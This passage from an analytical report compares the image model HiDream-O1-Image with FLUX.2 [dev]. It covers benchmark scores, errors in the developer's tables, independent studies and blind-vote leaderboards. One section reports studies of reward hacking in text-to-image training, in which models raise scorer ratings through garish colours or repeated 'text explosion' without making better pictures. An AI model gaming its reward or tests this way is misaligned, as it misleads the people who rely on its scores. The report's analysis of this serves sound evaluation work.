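| Science | 9.68 | 8.67 | +1.01 |
| Others | 10.09 | 9.11 | +0.98 |
| All | 10.37 | 9.28 | +1.09 |

A difference of 1.09 corresponds to a 75% chance that people would choose HiDream-O1-Image's picture. The true prediction would be somewhat lower, because the difference varies between prompts and averaging over them pulls the figure towards 50%. The same formula gives 59% for characters and 83% for products. If these predictions were accurate, HiDream-O1-Image would comfortably win blind votes against FLUX.2 [dev].

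There are good reasons to doubt the HPSv3 scores. In its developers' own tests, HPSv3 picked the image people preferred in 76.9% of pairs, and its ranking of eleven models had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. But those models' scores ranged widely, from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, and a scorer can rank such a wide field well and still be wrong about two strong models. Averaging over 12,000 prompts cancels out random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias toward one style.

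The scores also look odd across papers. Ma and colleagues give FLUX.1 [dev] 10.43, which is more than a point above the 9.28 that HiDream.ai lists for FLUX.2 [dev] and slightly above HiDream-O1-Image's 10.37. They score Kolors higher than even the 200B+ HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, which has 10.47. The two teams may have run the test differently. In that case, scores are comparable only within one table, and only if HiDream.ai, which doesn't describe its settings, treated every model alike.

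Another explanation is that HPSv3 gives higher scores to images that resemble the ones it was trained on, which came from FLUX.1 [dev], Kolors and other models of that generation. GPT Image 2's score fits this explanation. It scored 10.21 in HiDream.ai's table, below HiDream-O1-Image, although human voters rated it highest of the six models compared in *Boogu-Image-0.1*.

HPSv3 also can't detect fine detail, because Ma and colleagues shrank the training pictures to 448 × 448 pixels. A 2,048 × 2,048 picture shrunk to that size keeps about 5% of its pixels. If HiDream.ai's test pictures were shrunk the same way, small lettering and skin texture had little effect on the scores. The faint grid that can appear between HiDream-O1-Image's patches would also mostly vanish.

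### Training on the same kind of score

During reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues rewarded HiDream-O1-Image for text accuracy and aesthetic quality, among other things. These benchmarks measure much the same qualities. A model trained this way may learn to get higher scores from the scoring program without making better pictures. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as reward scores going up while people judge the pictures to be worse.

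Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of a small image model, Janus-Pro-1B, on different rewards. The copy trained on HPS, an older relative of HPSv3, got higher HPS and aesthetic scores, but its pictures matched their prompts less well. Colours became garish and backgrounds unrealistic, and the scores collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Combining HPS with an object detector made training steadier but left the same biases in place.

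Every copy, whatever its reward, also produced deformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made for the same prompt with one picture sound and the other visibly flawed, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and a widely used aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. Training on such rewards does not discourage deformities. Cai and colleagues write that their combined rewards suppress artifacts, but they publish no measurement of this effect.

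In the same experiments, HPS training brought real improvement along with the garish colours. It raised the realism score on WISE, a benchmark outside the training rewards, from 0.355 to 0.452, and the overall score from 0.278 to 0.359. However, Janus-Pro-1B was weak to begin with, and a stronger model has less to gain from an imperfect reward.

HiDream.ai hasn't disclosed whether it used HPSv3 as a reward in training. The technical report mentions HPSv3 only as a test and attributes the rewards to "our reward models" without naming them. HPSv3 would have been an ordinary choice, since Geng and colleagues trained X-Omni partly on HPSv2, and Tai and colleagues used HPSv2.1 in the same way. If HiDream.ai did train on HPSv3, the 1.09-point lead would show mainly that the training worked.

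Optimising for HPSv3 can produce a gain of that size. Ma and colleagues used existing models to generate a batch of pictures, then used the picture with the highest HPSv3 score as the starting point for the next batch. After four rounds, the average score had risen from 11.59 to 12.84, a gain of 1.25, with no change to any model's parameters. In a study with 100 pictures, people preferred those chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward, an older scorer, 87% of the time, which shows that HPSv3 is the better target of the two. The study didn't include pictures chosen without a scorer, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.25-point gain people would notice.

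Rewards for lettering have worked better. Tai and colleagues trained Qwen-Image for 1,000 steps on general preference scores and then for another 1,000 on a text-recognition reward, using four GPUs. On CVTG-Hard, a selection of the hardest CVTG-2K prompts, English word accuracy rose from 0.631 to 0.879. Adding a module that steers the model's attention towards each piece of text raised it only to 0.886, so nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning. With both changes, the CVTG-2K score rose from 0.829 to 0.940. The GenEval score, which measures how well a model follows prompts, rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.88.

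Examples from other projects fit these numbers. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) shows images in which training on a text-recognition reward corrected misplaced, wrong, missing and extra letters. X-Omni often misspelled text and drew distorted bodies before reinforcement learning, and Geng and colleagues report that its lettering and general quality improved steadily during the training. Such rewards are also common, and *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0, Seedream 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the models trained with them.

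Text rewards are harder to cheat because they measure something closer to the goal. If a program can read "Explore Now" on a brochure, a person probably can too, whereas a high aesthetic score is only a guess about taste. A model can still cheat in two ways. It can draw malformed letters, which Zhu and colleagues found even in Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.0, or it can fill the picture with repeated text so that the right words appear somewhere. Tai and colleagues call this repetition "text explosion" and built a penalty against it. Their reward shrinks once a picture contains more than 1.5 times the requested amount of text, and at twice the requested amount it is multiplied by 1/(2 − 1.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67. Cai and colleagues don't mention such a penalty, and CVTG-2K's word accuracy wouldn't show that it was missing.

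HiDream-O1-Image's text scores probably reflect a real ability to produce readable words, although the last few percentage points are probably somewhat inflated. The scores are weak evidence for its architecture, because Qwen-Image gained 0.111 on CVTG-2K, more than five times HiDream-O1-Image's lead over FLUX.2 [dev], while keeping its VAE and separate text encoder. The HPSv3 lead is the least trustworthy of the text-to-image results, because HPSv3 is poor at detecting flaws and may have been a training target.

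### Editing and personalisation

The technical report's last three tables, which cover editing and personalisation, omit FLUX.2 [dev], so they provide no evidence for the claim beyond text-to-image generation. The closest model they include is its predecessor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which appears in the two editing tables.

| Test (overall score) | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit | Best rival's closed model |
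|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEdit | 7.60 | 6.34 | 7.41 | 7.67 (GPT Image 2) |
| ImgEdit | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.27 | 4.73 (GPT Image 2) |
| UniSubject, 2–3 subjects | 7.95 | – | 7.50 | 8.50 (Nano Banana 2.0) |
| UniSubject, 4–8 subjects | 7.47 | – | 5.34 | 8.01 (Seedream 4.0) |
| UniSubject, 9–11 subjects | 7.65 | – | 2.71 | 7.98 (Nano Banana 2.0) |

On GEdit, HiDream-O1-Image scores well above FLUX.1 Kontext, close to GPT Image 2, and higher than Qwen-Image-Edit. On ImgEdit, it leads FLUX.1 Kontext by only 0.14 and scores lower than Qwen-Image-Edit.

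Each of the 300 cases in UniSubject, HiDream.ai's own test, combines one person with one to ten objects, such as clothes, a car or furniture. Qwen2.5-VL-72B grades how well the picture follows the prompt and how faithfully it preserves each subject, and the overall score is the mean of the two. HiDream-O1-Image outscores every other open model in the table, leading the best of them by 0.45 with two or three subjects, 0.28 with four to eight and 0.92 with nine to eleven. HiDream.ai did not include FLUX.2 [dev], although it accepts up to ten reference images and could have been tested on all but the largest cases.

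### Errors in the tables

Cai and colleagues report different UniSubject results in their text and their table. HiDream-O1-Image's overall score is 7.50 for four to eight subjects and 7.48 for nine to eleven in the text, but 7.47 and 7.65 in the table. The table is probably right, because its overall scores equal the mean of the two component scores beside them. For nine to eleven subjects, (8.35 + 6.95)/2 = 7.65. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier draft. They are 0.03 higher than the table's for four to eight subjects and 0.17 lower for nine to eleven, so they don't consistently favor the model.

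A more serious problem in the same table is that HiDream-O1-Image and Seedream 4.0 have the same three HPSv3 values (10.45, 9.53 and 9.78). The two models differ on every other measure in the table, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone probably copied one row's values into the other. Nothing in the report shows which model the values belong to, so they are unreliable for both. In the main HPSv3 table, the two models have different scores, 10.37 for HiDream-O1-Image and 9.32 for Seedream 4.0.

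The CVTG-2K table has at least one error of its own. It gives RAG-Diffusion, an older research model, a CLIP score of 0.7797, the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large four rows below. Tai and colleagues report 0.6688 for RAG-Diffusion. The table also lists TextCrafter, the method from the CVTG-2K paper, with Qwen-Image's parameter count but a word accuracy of 0.7370. Tai and colleagues report 0.9400 for TextCrafter on Qwen-Image, higher than the scores of both HiDream-O1-Image and the Pro model. The lower figure presumably comes from an earlier version of TextCrafter on a different base model.

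None of these errors involves a score for FLUX.2 [dev], but they are a reason for someone else to check the tables. The model card repeats the CVTG-2K errors, and its update log lists no corrected version of the report as of its latest entry, dated 22 June 2026.

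## Independent studies of the released models

Three studies published between June and October 2026 generated their own images with both HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev]. In the two that cover general prompts, FLUX.2 [dev] follows the prompt more accurately. HiDream-O1-Image renders Chinese text better, though in the largest study its lead is much smaller than HiDream.ai's tables suggest.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* reports seven GenEval scores and six DPG-Bench scores for HiDream-O1-Image, all identical to HiDream.ai's. Its developers almost certainly copied them, so the scores don't independently confirm HiDream.ai's results. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) did run the full checkpoint, but it studies human perception of naturalness and used 512 × 512-pixel images, a sixteenth the area of those in the model's last pre-training stage.

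### How QC-T2I-Bench scores a picture

In the largest of the three studies, *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (August 2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom introduced a benchmark called QC-T2I-Bench and tested 13 open models on it. They took 6,573 prompts from six public sources and gave them to every model in both English and Chinese.

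A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, first split each prompt into about 14 yes-or-no questions. Each question covers one visible requirement, and "yes" always means that the picture meets it. Each question counts towards one of 21 capabilities, based on its subject, so a single prompt can test objects, colours and positions.

The questions form a graph in which some depend on others. If the picture has no kettle, the questions about its colour and position are not scored, and the model loses one mark instead of three. This is lenient towards models that leave objects out, but when Zhao and colleagues counted the unscored questions as failures, only two positions in the ranking changed.

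Lettering has a separate score, because a judge that answers yes or no may accept a sign with a wrong letter in it. A vision-language model from the Qwen3-VL family transcribes the text in each picture, and a program matches the transcription to the requested text. If $D_i$ is the number of edits needed to correct the text in picture $i$, and $L_i$ is the length of the requested text, the score is

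$$S_{\text{text}} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i L_i}\right).$$

Long texts therefore affect the score more than short ones. If one picture has 1 error in 10 characters and another has 27 in 90, the score is 1 − 28/100 = 0.72, whereas the average of the two pictures' separate scores would be 0.80.

The last step combines the capabilities. They fall into five groups: objects and other entities (5 capabilities), text (1), attributes (6), relations (4) and high-level semantics (5), which includes cultural and scientific knowledge. With $T_g$ capabilities in group $g$ and a score $S_t$ for each capability $t$, the total is

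$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{g=1}^{5}\frac{1}{T_g}\sum_{t \in g} S_t .$$

Text therefore makes up a fifth of the total on its own, while a single attribute such as colour makes up a thirtieth.

### FLUX.2 [dev] ahead in English and Chinese

FLUX.2 [dev] came first of the 13 models in English and third in Chinese. The model that Zhao and colleagues label HiDream-O1 came seventh in English and sixth in Chinese. The table also includes two smaller models with the conventional design: FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, which is nominally about the same size as HiDream-O1-Image, and Z-Image, which has a 6B transformer.

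| Language and group | FLUX.2 [dev] | HiDream-O1 | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Z-Image Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: total | 89.48 | 86.80 | 87.08 | 88.11 |
| English: entities | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| English: text | 78.6 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 79.1 |
| English: attributes | 94.7 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| English: relations | 89.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| English: semantics | 87.1 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
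| Chinese: total | 88.60 | 87.00 | 85.35 | 89.15 |
| Chinese: entities | 97.2 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Chinese: text | 74.4 | 76.1 | 61.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese: attributes | 94.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Chinese: relations | 89.6 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Chinese: semantics | 87.3 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 |

In English, FLUX.2 [dev] leads by 2.68 points. Text accounts for 1.10 points of that lead, and each of the other groups for between 0.3 and 0.45. In Chinese, the lead shrinks to 1.60 because HiDream-O1 scores 1.7 points higher on text. Without the text group, FLUX.2 [dev] would lead by about 2.0 points in English and 2.5 in Chinese, so its lead doesn't depend on the heavy weight given to text.

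A two-point gap widens when a prompt has many requirements. If a prompt sets ten requirements for attributes and each succeeds or fails independently, then at the English rates in the table, FLUX.2 [dev] would meet all ten in 58% of pictures and HiDream-O1 in 47%. Across all 13 models, Zhao and colleagues found that success on a whole group of linked requirements fell from 80.7% when the group involved two capabilities to 37.2% when it involved seven or more.

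These results conflict with HiDream.ai's tables in two places. On GenEval, HiDream-O1-Image owed its lead to placing objects correctly, but on QC-T2I-Bench FLUX.2 [dev] is ahead on relations in both languages. The relations score averages four capabilities, so HiDream-O1-Image could still be better at position alone. On LongText-Bench, HiDream-O1-Image led by 1.6 points in English and 22.1 in Chinese; on QC-T2I-Bench it trails by 5.5 in English and leads by 1.7 in Chinese. The tests differ in prompts and scoring, and most models score lower on QC-T2I-Bench, but HiDream-O1-Image's scores are lower by about 25 points in English and 22 in Chinese, compared with 15 and 12 for Qwen-Image. HiDream-O1-Image's near-perfect LongText-Bench scores evidently don't carry over to a more varied set of prompts.

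The smaller models' scores make it harder to credit the pixel-based design for HiDream-O1's results. Z-Image Base beats HiDream-O1 in both languages, although it has a VAE and a smaller image transformer. In English, nearly all of its lead comes from text, which Cai and colleagues say benefits most from removing the VAE. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B is slightly ahead of HiDream-O1 in English and clearly behind in Chinese, where it scores 15 points lower on text but higher in every other group. HiDream-O1 still scores much higher than HiDream-I1, which scored 75.66 in English and 65.02 in Chinese.

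### How firm the ranking is

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on their choice of prompts. They drew 2,000 random resamples of the prompts, keeping each prompt's questions together, and recomputed the scores each time. For 68 of the 78 pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores excluded zero.

The main paper doesn't print the interval for FLUX.2 [dev] against HiDream-O1, but its other figures make luck in the choice of prompts a very unlikely explanation for the English result. When the prompts were resampled, FLUX.2 [dev] came first in 55.2% of the draws and ERNIE-Image, a model from Baidu, in the other 44.8%, so HiDream-O1 never came first. It could have finished above FLUX.2 [dev] only in draws where FLUX.2 [dev] fell to third place or lower, and the 95% interval for FLUX.2 [dev]'s rank runs from first to second. These figures don't cover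 the smaller Chinese gap, and resampling prompts can't correct for a judge that consistently favours one model's style.

Zhao and colleagues also do not say which checkpoint they tested. The label "HiDream-O1" could mean the full model, Dev or Dev-2604, and they report only that they used official defaults. If they ran one of the 28-step checkpoints, the result may understate the full model's performance.

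The paper also reports GPU time per megapixel of output. FLUX.2 [dev] took 63.34 seconds, more than twice ERNIE-Image's 28.15, while choosing among the 13 models at random took 19.20 on average. The paper gives no separate figure for HiDream-O1-Image, so it doesn't show how much more GPU time FLUX.2 [dev] uses for its higher accuracy.

### A second test on general prompts

Two months earlier, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had found a wider gap using their benchmark, *WeGenBench*. Most of them work at Tencent, which makes one of the tested models, HunyuanImage-3.0, but neither HiDream-O1-Image nor FLUX.2 [dev]. The benchmark has 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. In each language, half the prompts test general scenes and half test lettering. The team ran every open model with its official default settings.

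They scored pictures made from general prompts in three ways. A vision-language model answered a checklist of nearly 18,000 yes-or-no questions. Another model, which they had fine-tuned on expert reviews, rated each picture as a whole from 1 to 10, deducting points for errors. For aesthetics, a judge compared each picture with reference pictures that human experts had sorted into six quality levels, from 0 to 5. A picture with a deformed body or an impossible object could not get a high level, however attractive it looked.

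| WeGenBench | HiDream-O1 | FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist (0–1) | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Expert-style review (1–10) | 6.11 | 7.91 |
| Aesthetics (0–5) | 2.30 | 2.69 |
| Pictures at the two lowest quality levels | 19.1% | 7.3% |
| Checklist, prompts with spatial relations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Checklist, prompts about culture | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Requested text segments with no errors | 0.54 | 0.38 |
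| Similarity to all requested text | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Share of requested characters present | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Share of drawn characters that are correct | 0.51 | 0.55 |

HiDream-O1-Image had the lowest review and aesthetics scores of all 18 configurations. Almost a fifth of its pictures were in the two lowest quality levels, which represent severe structural failures. With 2,000 pictures per model, the difference from FLUX.2 [dev] is about eleven standard errors. The spatial relations result is also more specific than the relations group in QC-T2I-Bench, and it suggests that HiDream-O1-Image's GenEval advantage in placing two objects doesn't extend to more complicated scenes.

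The aesthetics result contradicts the HPSv3 scores in HiDream.ai's tables, where HiDream-O1-Image is well ahead. Liang and colleagues tested their own method and HPSv3 against expert judgments of 2,000 pairs of pictures. Their method's ranking of 16 models had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.24 for HPSv3. They were validating a competing method, so an independent check would be useful. But HPSv3's correlation was far below the 0.94 that Ma and colleagues reported for it on older models, which strengthens the case for disregarding HiDream-O1-Image's HPSv3 lead.

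HiDream-O1-Image draws more of the requested characters than FLUX.2 [dev] and gets far more text segments exactly right, but it also draws more text that nobody asked for. If a prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN" and the picture shows that word plus four stray letters, all the requested characters are present but only half of the drawn ones are correct. CVTG-2K's word accuracy doesn't count stray text, so it favours HiDream-O1-Image. The texts in WeGenBench are short, averaging 3.6 words in English and 21.5 characters in Chinese.

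### Pages full of text

*UltraText Bench* (October 2026) sets a much harder task. Each of its 432 prompts describes a scene such as a menu, newspaper page or invoice, and spells out the text for 4 to 12 places in it. The easiest English prompts average about 490 characters and the hardest about 2,390. In Chinese, the range is from about 390 to 740. The benchmark's developers planned four pictures per prompt for each model, used each model's standard settings, and tested the full and Dev checkpoints separately.

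Q-Judger, a vision-language model, compares each picture with the complete list of requested texts and their positions. The overall score is 60% accuracy and completeness, 30% legibility, 5% layout, and 5% how naturally the text fits the scene.

| Language and difficulty | HiDream-O1-Image | HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hard | 80.95 | 69.76 | 86.79 |
| English, very hard | 51.51 | 45.29 | 63.61 |
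| English, extreme | 29.53 | 29.27 | 35.66 |
| Chinese, hard | 55.33 | 46.51 | 33.29 |
| Chinese, very hard | 27.80 | 26.66 | 14.97 |
| Chinese, extreme | 28.23 | 25.12 | 11.84 |
| Both languages, overall | 45.56 | 40.44 | 41.03 |

FLUX.2 [dev] scores higher than both HiDream checkpoints at every level in English and lower than both at every level in Chinese. Averaged over the three levels, the full HiDream checkpoint trails FLUX.2 [dev] by 8 points in English and leads by 17 in Chinese. Its higher overall score therefore depends on giving the two languages equal weight, and isn't relevant to someone who only makes English documents. Neither model is dependable on such pages. The open model Boogu-Image-0.1-Base scored 77.89 overall, and the closed GPT Image 2 scored 99.35.

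The missing label in QC-T2I-Bench matters because the full checkpoint and Dev can score differently. On the easiest English prompts, Dev scores 11 points lower, almost twice the gap between the full checkpoint and FLUX.2 [dev]. Distillation evidently reduces accuracy more than sharpness, since Dev's legibility score is slightly higher than the full checkpoint's (63.06 against 62.56).

These scores depend on a judge, Q-Judger, whose reliability for this task is unknown. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 130,000 pictures that art-school graduates had marked. It graded 56 aspects of a picture as fail, pass or excellent, and its ranking of 18 models correlated with that of human experts at 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. *UltraText Bench* used the same judge with new instructions, marks from 0 to 100 and the original reasoning step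 switched off, so the earlier validation doesn't cover this use.

Ten people checked the new scores, but *UltraText Bench* gives no figure for how closely they agreed with the judge. It does show individual scoring errors, including full marks in every category for a picture with visibly damaged small characters. The study also reports no confidence intervals, so the 4.5-point difference in overall score is less certain than the consistent pattern by language.

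### Running HiDream-O1-Image without its prompt agent

In QC-T2I-Bench, Zhao and colleagues switched off every model's optional prompt rewriting so that all 13 received the same prompts. This suits a comparison of image models, because the ranking would otherwise partly measure the language models that rewrite the prompts.

It may also put HiDream-O1-Image at a disadvantage, because ordinary requests don't resemble its training captions. The QC-T2I-Bench scores therefore apply to people who type their own prompts directly into the model, and may understate the results for people who follow HiDream.ai's advice for complicated requests.

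The pattern of scores gives little sign that the missing agent was the main problem. In English, HiDream-O1 comes closest to FLUX.2 [dev] in the semantics group, which includes knowledge and logic, where the agent's reasoning should help most. Its largest deficit is in text, where an agent can add little when the prompt already gives the exact words. HiDream-O1's total is also slightly higher in Chinese than in English, even though the lack of an agent to turn Chinese requests into English prompts might have hurt the Chinese results in particular.

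Liang and colleagues tested some other models with and without rewriting or a reasoning step before image generation, which gives an idea of how large the effect can be.

| Model in WeGenBench | Review score, off → on | Aesthetics, off → on | Text accuracy (F1), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 7.87 → 7.72 | 2.65 → 2.59 | 0.75 → 0.65 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | 8.26 → 8.32 | 2.65 → 2.74 | 0.69 → 0.63 |
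| SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT | 7.72 → 7.81 | 2.38 → 2.41 | 0.74 → 0.72 |

Prompt rewriting raised the review score and aesthetics by at most 0.09 each, whereas HiDream-O1 trails FLUX.2 [dev] by 1.80 and 0.39 on these measures. Text accuracy fell in all three cases, and Liang and colleagues explain that rewriting can introduce text the user didn't request. These effects are much smaller than the gains of 5.8 to 16.7 points that Kamath and colleagues measured on GenEval, probably because GenEval's prompts are only a few words long and leave the rewriter much to fill in, while WeGenBench's English prompts average 31 words.

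Liang and colleagues don't say whether HiDream-O1-Image's prompt-rewriting agent was on in their test. Rewriting could explain the model's stray text, since it also made ERNIE-Image-Turbo add text. But Z-Image, which they don't list among the models with rewriting, shows almost the same combination of complete lettering and extra text.

None of the three studies reports HiDream-O1-Image both with and without its agent. *GenOlympiad* (2026), another recent benchmark, measured the effect of rewriting on GPT-Image-2.5 but did not test HiDream-O1-Image. In QC-T2I-Bench, FLUX.2 [dev] also ran without its optional rewriting. To overtake it in English, HiDream-O1-Image would have to gain at least 2.7 points more from rewriting than FLUX.2 [dev] does.

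## Blind votes by users

In blind votes, people slightly prefer FLUX.2 [dev] to the full HiDream-O1-Image checkpoint. HiDream.ai's claim to have overtaken FLUX.2 [dev] in public voting concerns a different checkpoint, Dev-2604. In June 2026, Dev-2604 had a higher rating than FLUX.2 [dev], but by September it was no longer on the leaderboard.

### How votes become ratings

When Artificial Analysis opened its text-to-image arena in 2024, it showed visitors a prompt and two pictures from different models, and asked which better reflected the prompt. The arena had more than 700 pictures from each model, and the first ranking used over 45,000 votes.

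The results appear on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of votes that A should win against B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 20 points gives 53%, 100 points 64% and 200 points 76%.

A chess player's rating changes after every game. Artificial Analysis instead calculates all the ratings together, by searching for the set that makes the observed votes most probable. In the usual version of this method, the Bradley–Terry model, the program maximises

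$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser}).$$

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the company has to choose the zero point. A rating therefore has no meaning outside its own leaderboard, and a model can lose hundreds of points without getting any worse if the zero point moves.

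A rating also differs from a model's overall share of wins, which depends on its opponents. In *Image Generators in the Arena*, an early news item on the site, Midjourney v6 had a rating of 1,176 and had won 71% of its matches, while Stable Diffusion 3 had a rating of 1,156 and had won 67%. The formula predicts that Midjourney would win only 53% of matches between the two. Their overall shares were higher because many of their other matches were against much weaker models.

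### The anonymous model "Peanut"

On 5 May 2026 a model called "Peanut" entered the arena in eighth place. Its maker was still anonymous when AI-Radar's *Peanut's Debut and the Anticipation for Open Weights* reported that the model's weights would soon be available. AI-Radar expected Peanut to pass Z-Image Turbo, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] and become the leading open model.

HiDream.ai released the full and Dev checkpoints three days later. Its model card, *HiDream-O1-Image*, attributes Peanut's debut to a different checkpoint, Dev-2604, which the company didn't release until 14 May. WaveSpeed's *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev*, a vendor's blog post, instead credits the eighth place to the earlier release.

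HiDream.ai's account is more plausible. The number 2604 looks like a year and month, as in Alibaba's Qwen Image Max 2512, which came out in December 2025. Dev-2604 would then date from April 2026, before Peanut entered the arena.

The June ranking also supports this. Artificial Analysis' *Wan 2.6 Image*, a mid-June page about another model, lists models in what appears to be the order of their ratings, with separate entries for the three HiDream checkpoints.

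| Model | Position in the mid-June list |
|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 | 12 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 28 |
| HiDream-O1-Image (full) | 48 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | 57 |

The list omits some models, so the true ranks are slightly worse than these positions. Even so, neither checkpoint from 8 May is close to eighth. Three of the eleven models above Dev-2604 came out in May, which could explain most of its drop from eighth to twelfth.

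The full checkpoint, whose benchmark scores HiDream.ai published, was therefore already behind FLUX.2 [dev] in the June votes and had not lost an earlier lead. The conflicting claims that HiDream is ahead and that FLUX is ahead on this board come largely from treating two checkpoints as one.

Why Dev-2604 did so much better than the full model is unclear. The lower-ranked Dev also takes 28 steps, so the number of steps can't be the reason. Dev-2604's focus on text-to-image or its separate prompt agent could have helped. The company hasn't said whether the arena images came from rewritten prompts.

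### Dev-2604 and FLUX.2 [dev] in June

On 21 June, Dev-2604 scored 1,187 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, second among models with open weights behind Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) at 1,230. Dev-2604 would be expected to win 44% of votes against the Nvidia model. Baidu's ERNIE Image was third at 1,167.

FLUX.2 [dev] also has open weights, so its rating can't have been higher than 1,167. Dev-2604 led it by at least 20 points, so its expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev] was at least 53%.

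The only exact rating for FLUX.2 [dev] on the old scale is 1,147, from an undated Aigazine article that predates HiDream.ai's release. If that rating still held in June, Dev-2604 would have won about 56% of votes against FLUX.2 [dev]. But ratings shift as new models and votes arrive, so "at least 53%" is the safer estimate. This supports a modest lead for Dev-2604 under the voting system of the time.

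### New voters and new prompts

Artificial Analysis replaced that system during the summer. By 9 September, it listed models, including HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev], in a noticeably different order. The 29 September leaderboard used a new scale, with FLUX.2 [dev] fixed at 1,000.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1 of the new benchmark, as it stood in November. The votes come from a large private pool of evaluators screened by the company, whereas in June they came from users of the arena. Evaluators must spend a minimum time on both pictures before voting, and they see short hints about what the prompt is meant to test.

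The prompts changed as well. Each now combines one of ten uses, such as advertising, film or interface design, with one of nine abilities, such as rendering text, arranging a layout or drawing hands. All combinations count equally. Artificial Analysis replaces some prompts every month and counts only votes on the new test set.

These changes also affected the order of the models. In June, ERNIE Image ranked above FLUX.2 [dev], but on the September board its expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev] was only 38%. The agentic version of Cosmos3 had an expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev] of at least 59% in June and 49% in September. Dev-2604's June lead might also have disappeared, but there is no way to check because it isn't on the September board.

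Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the absence. Its general rule for version 2.1 is to remove models that it no longer maintains or that have too few votes for a reliable rank. It may also hide some distilled models from the default view, but this is unlikely to explain the absence because the distilled HiDream-O1-Image-Dev is still listed.

The full HiDream-O1-Image checkpoint ranked below the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 9B in the June list and above it in September, so the new system did not particularly disadvantage HiDream-O1-Image.

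Under one of its new rules, Artificial Analysis retires prompts each month on which the higher-rated model of a pair doesn't win clearly more often than chance. This removes uninformative prompts, but it also tends to keep those on which voters agree with the existing ranking, so rating gaps could be somewhat larger than on a fixed set of prompts.

### The September ratings

The 29 September edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked the full HiDream checkpoint 64th of 165 entries and FLUX.2 [dev] 41st. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each rating.

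| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Votes | Expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1,035 | ±10 | 5,213 | 55% |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | 1,011 | ±7 | 12,106 | 52% |
| Ideogram 4.0 | 1,003 | ±8 | 10,531 | 50% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1,000 | Fixed | 19,992 | – |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 993 | ±8 | 11,807 | 49% |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 979 | ±8 | 11,545 | 47% |
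| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 941 | ±8 | 11,294 | 42% |
| Z-Image Turbo | 941 | ±9 | 8,425 | 42% |
| ERNIE Image | 913 | ±8 | 12,021 | 38% |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Dev | 877 | ±8 | 3,932 | 33% |

For HiDream-O1-Image, the gap of 21 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{21/400}}=\frac{1}{1+1.128}\approx 0.47,$$

and for Dev the gap of 123 points gives $1/(1+2.03)\approx 0.33$. These are predictions from each model's votes against all its opponents. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a separate count of the direct matches between HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev].

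"HiDream-O1-Image" on this board almost certainly means the full checkpoint of 8 May. HiDream.ai uses the name without a suffix for that checkpoint, and Artificial Analysis listed it separately from Dev and Dev-2604 in June. The API price next to the September entry is also eight times that of Dev, which fits a model that needs far more computation per picture.

The lead over the full checkpoint is small but unlikely to be luck. The interval of ±8 corresponds to an expected win rate of 46% to 48% for the full checkpoint, which excludes an even split. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent, while votes by the same person or on the same prompt can be related. But the interval would have to be 2.6 times as wide to include 1,000. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the 11,545 votes would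 have to carry only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones.

The interval for Dev looks too narrow. If $n$ votes are independent and all the matches are even, which is the most informative case, the 95% margin from those votes alone is about

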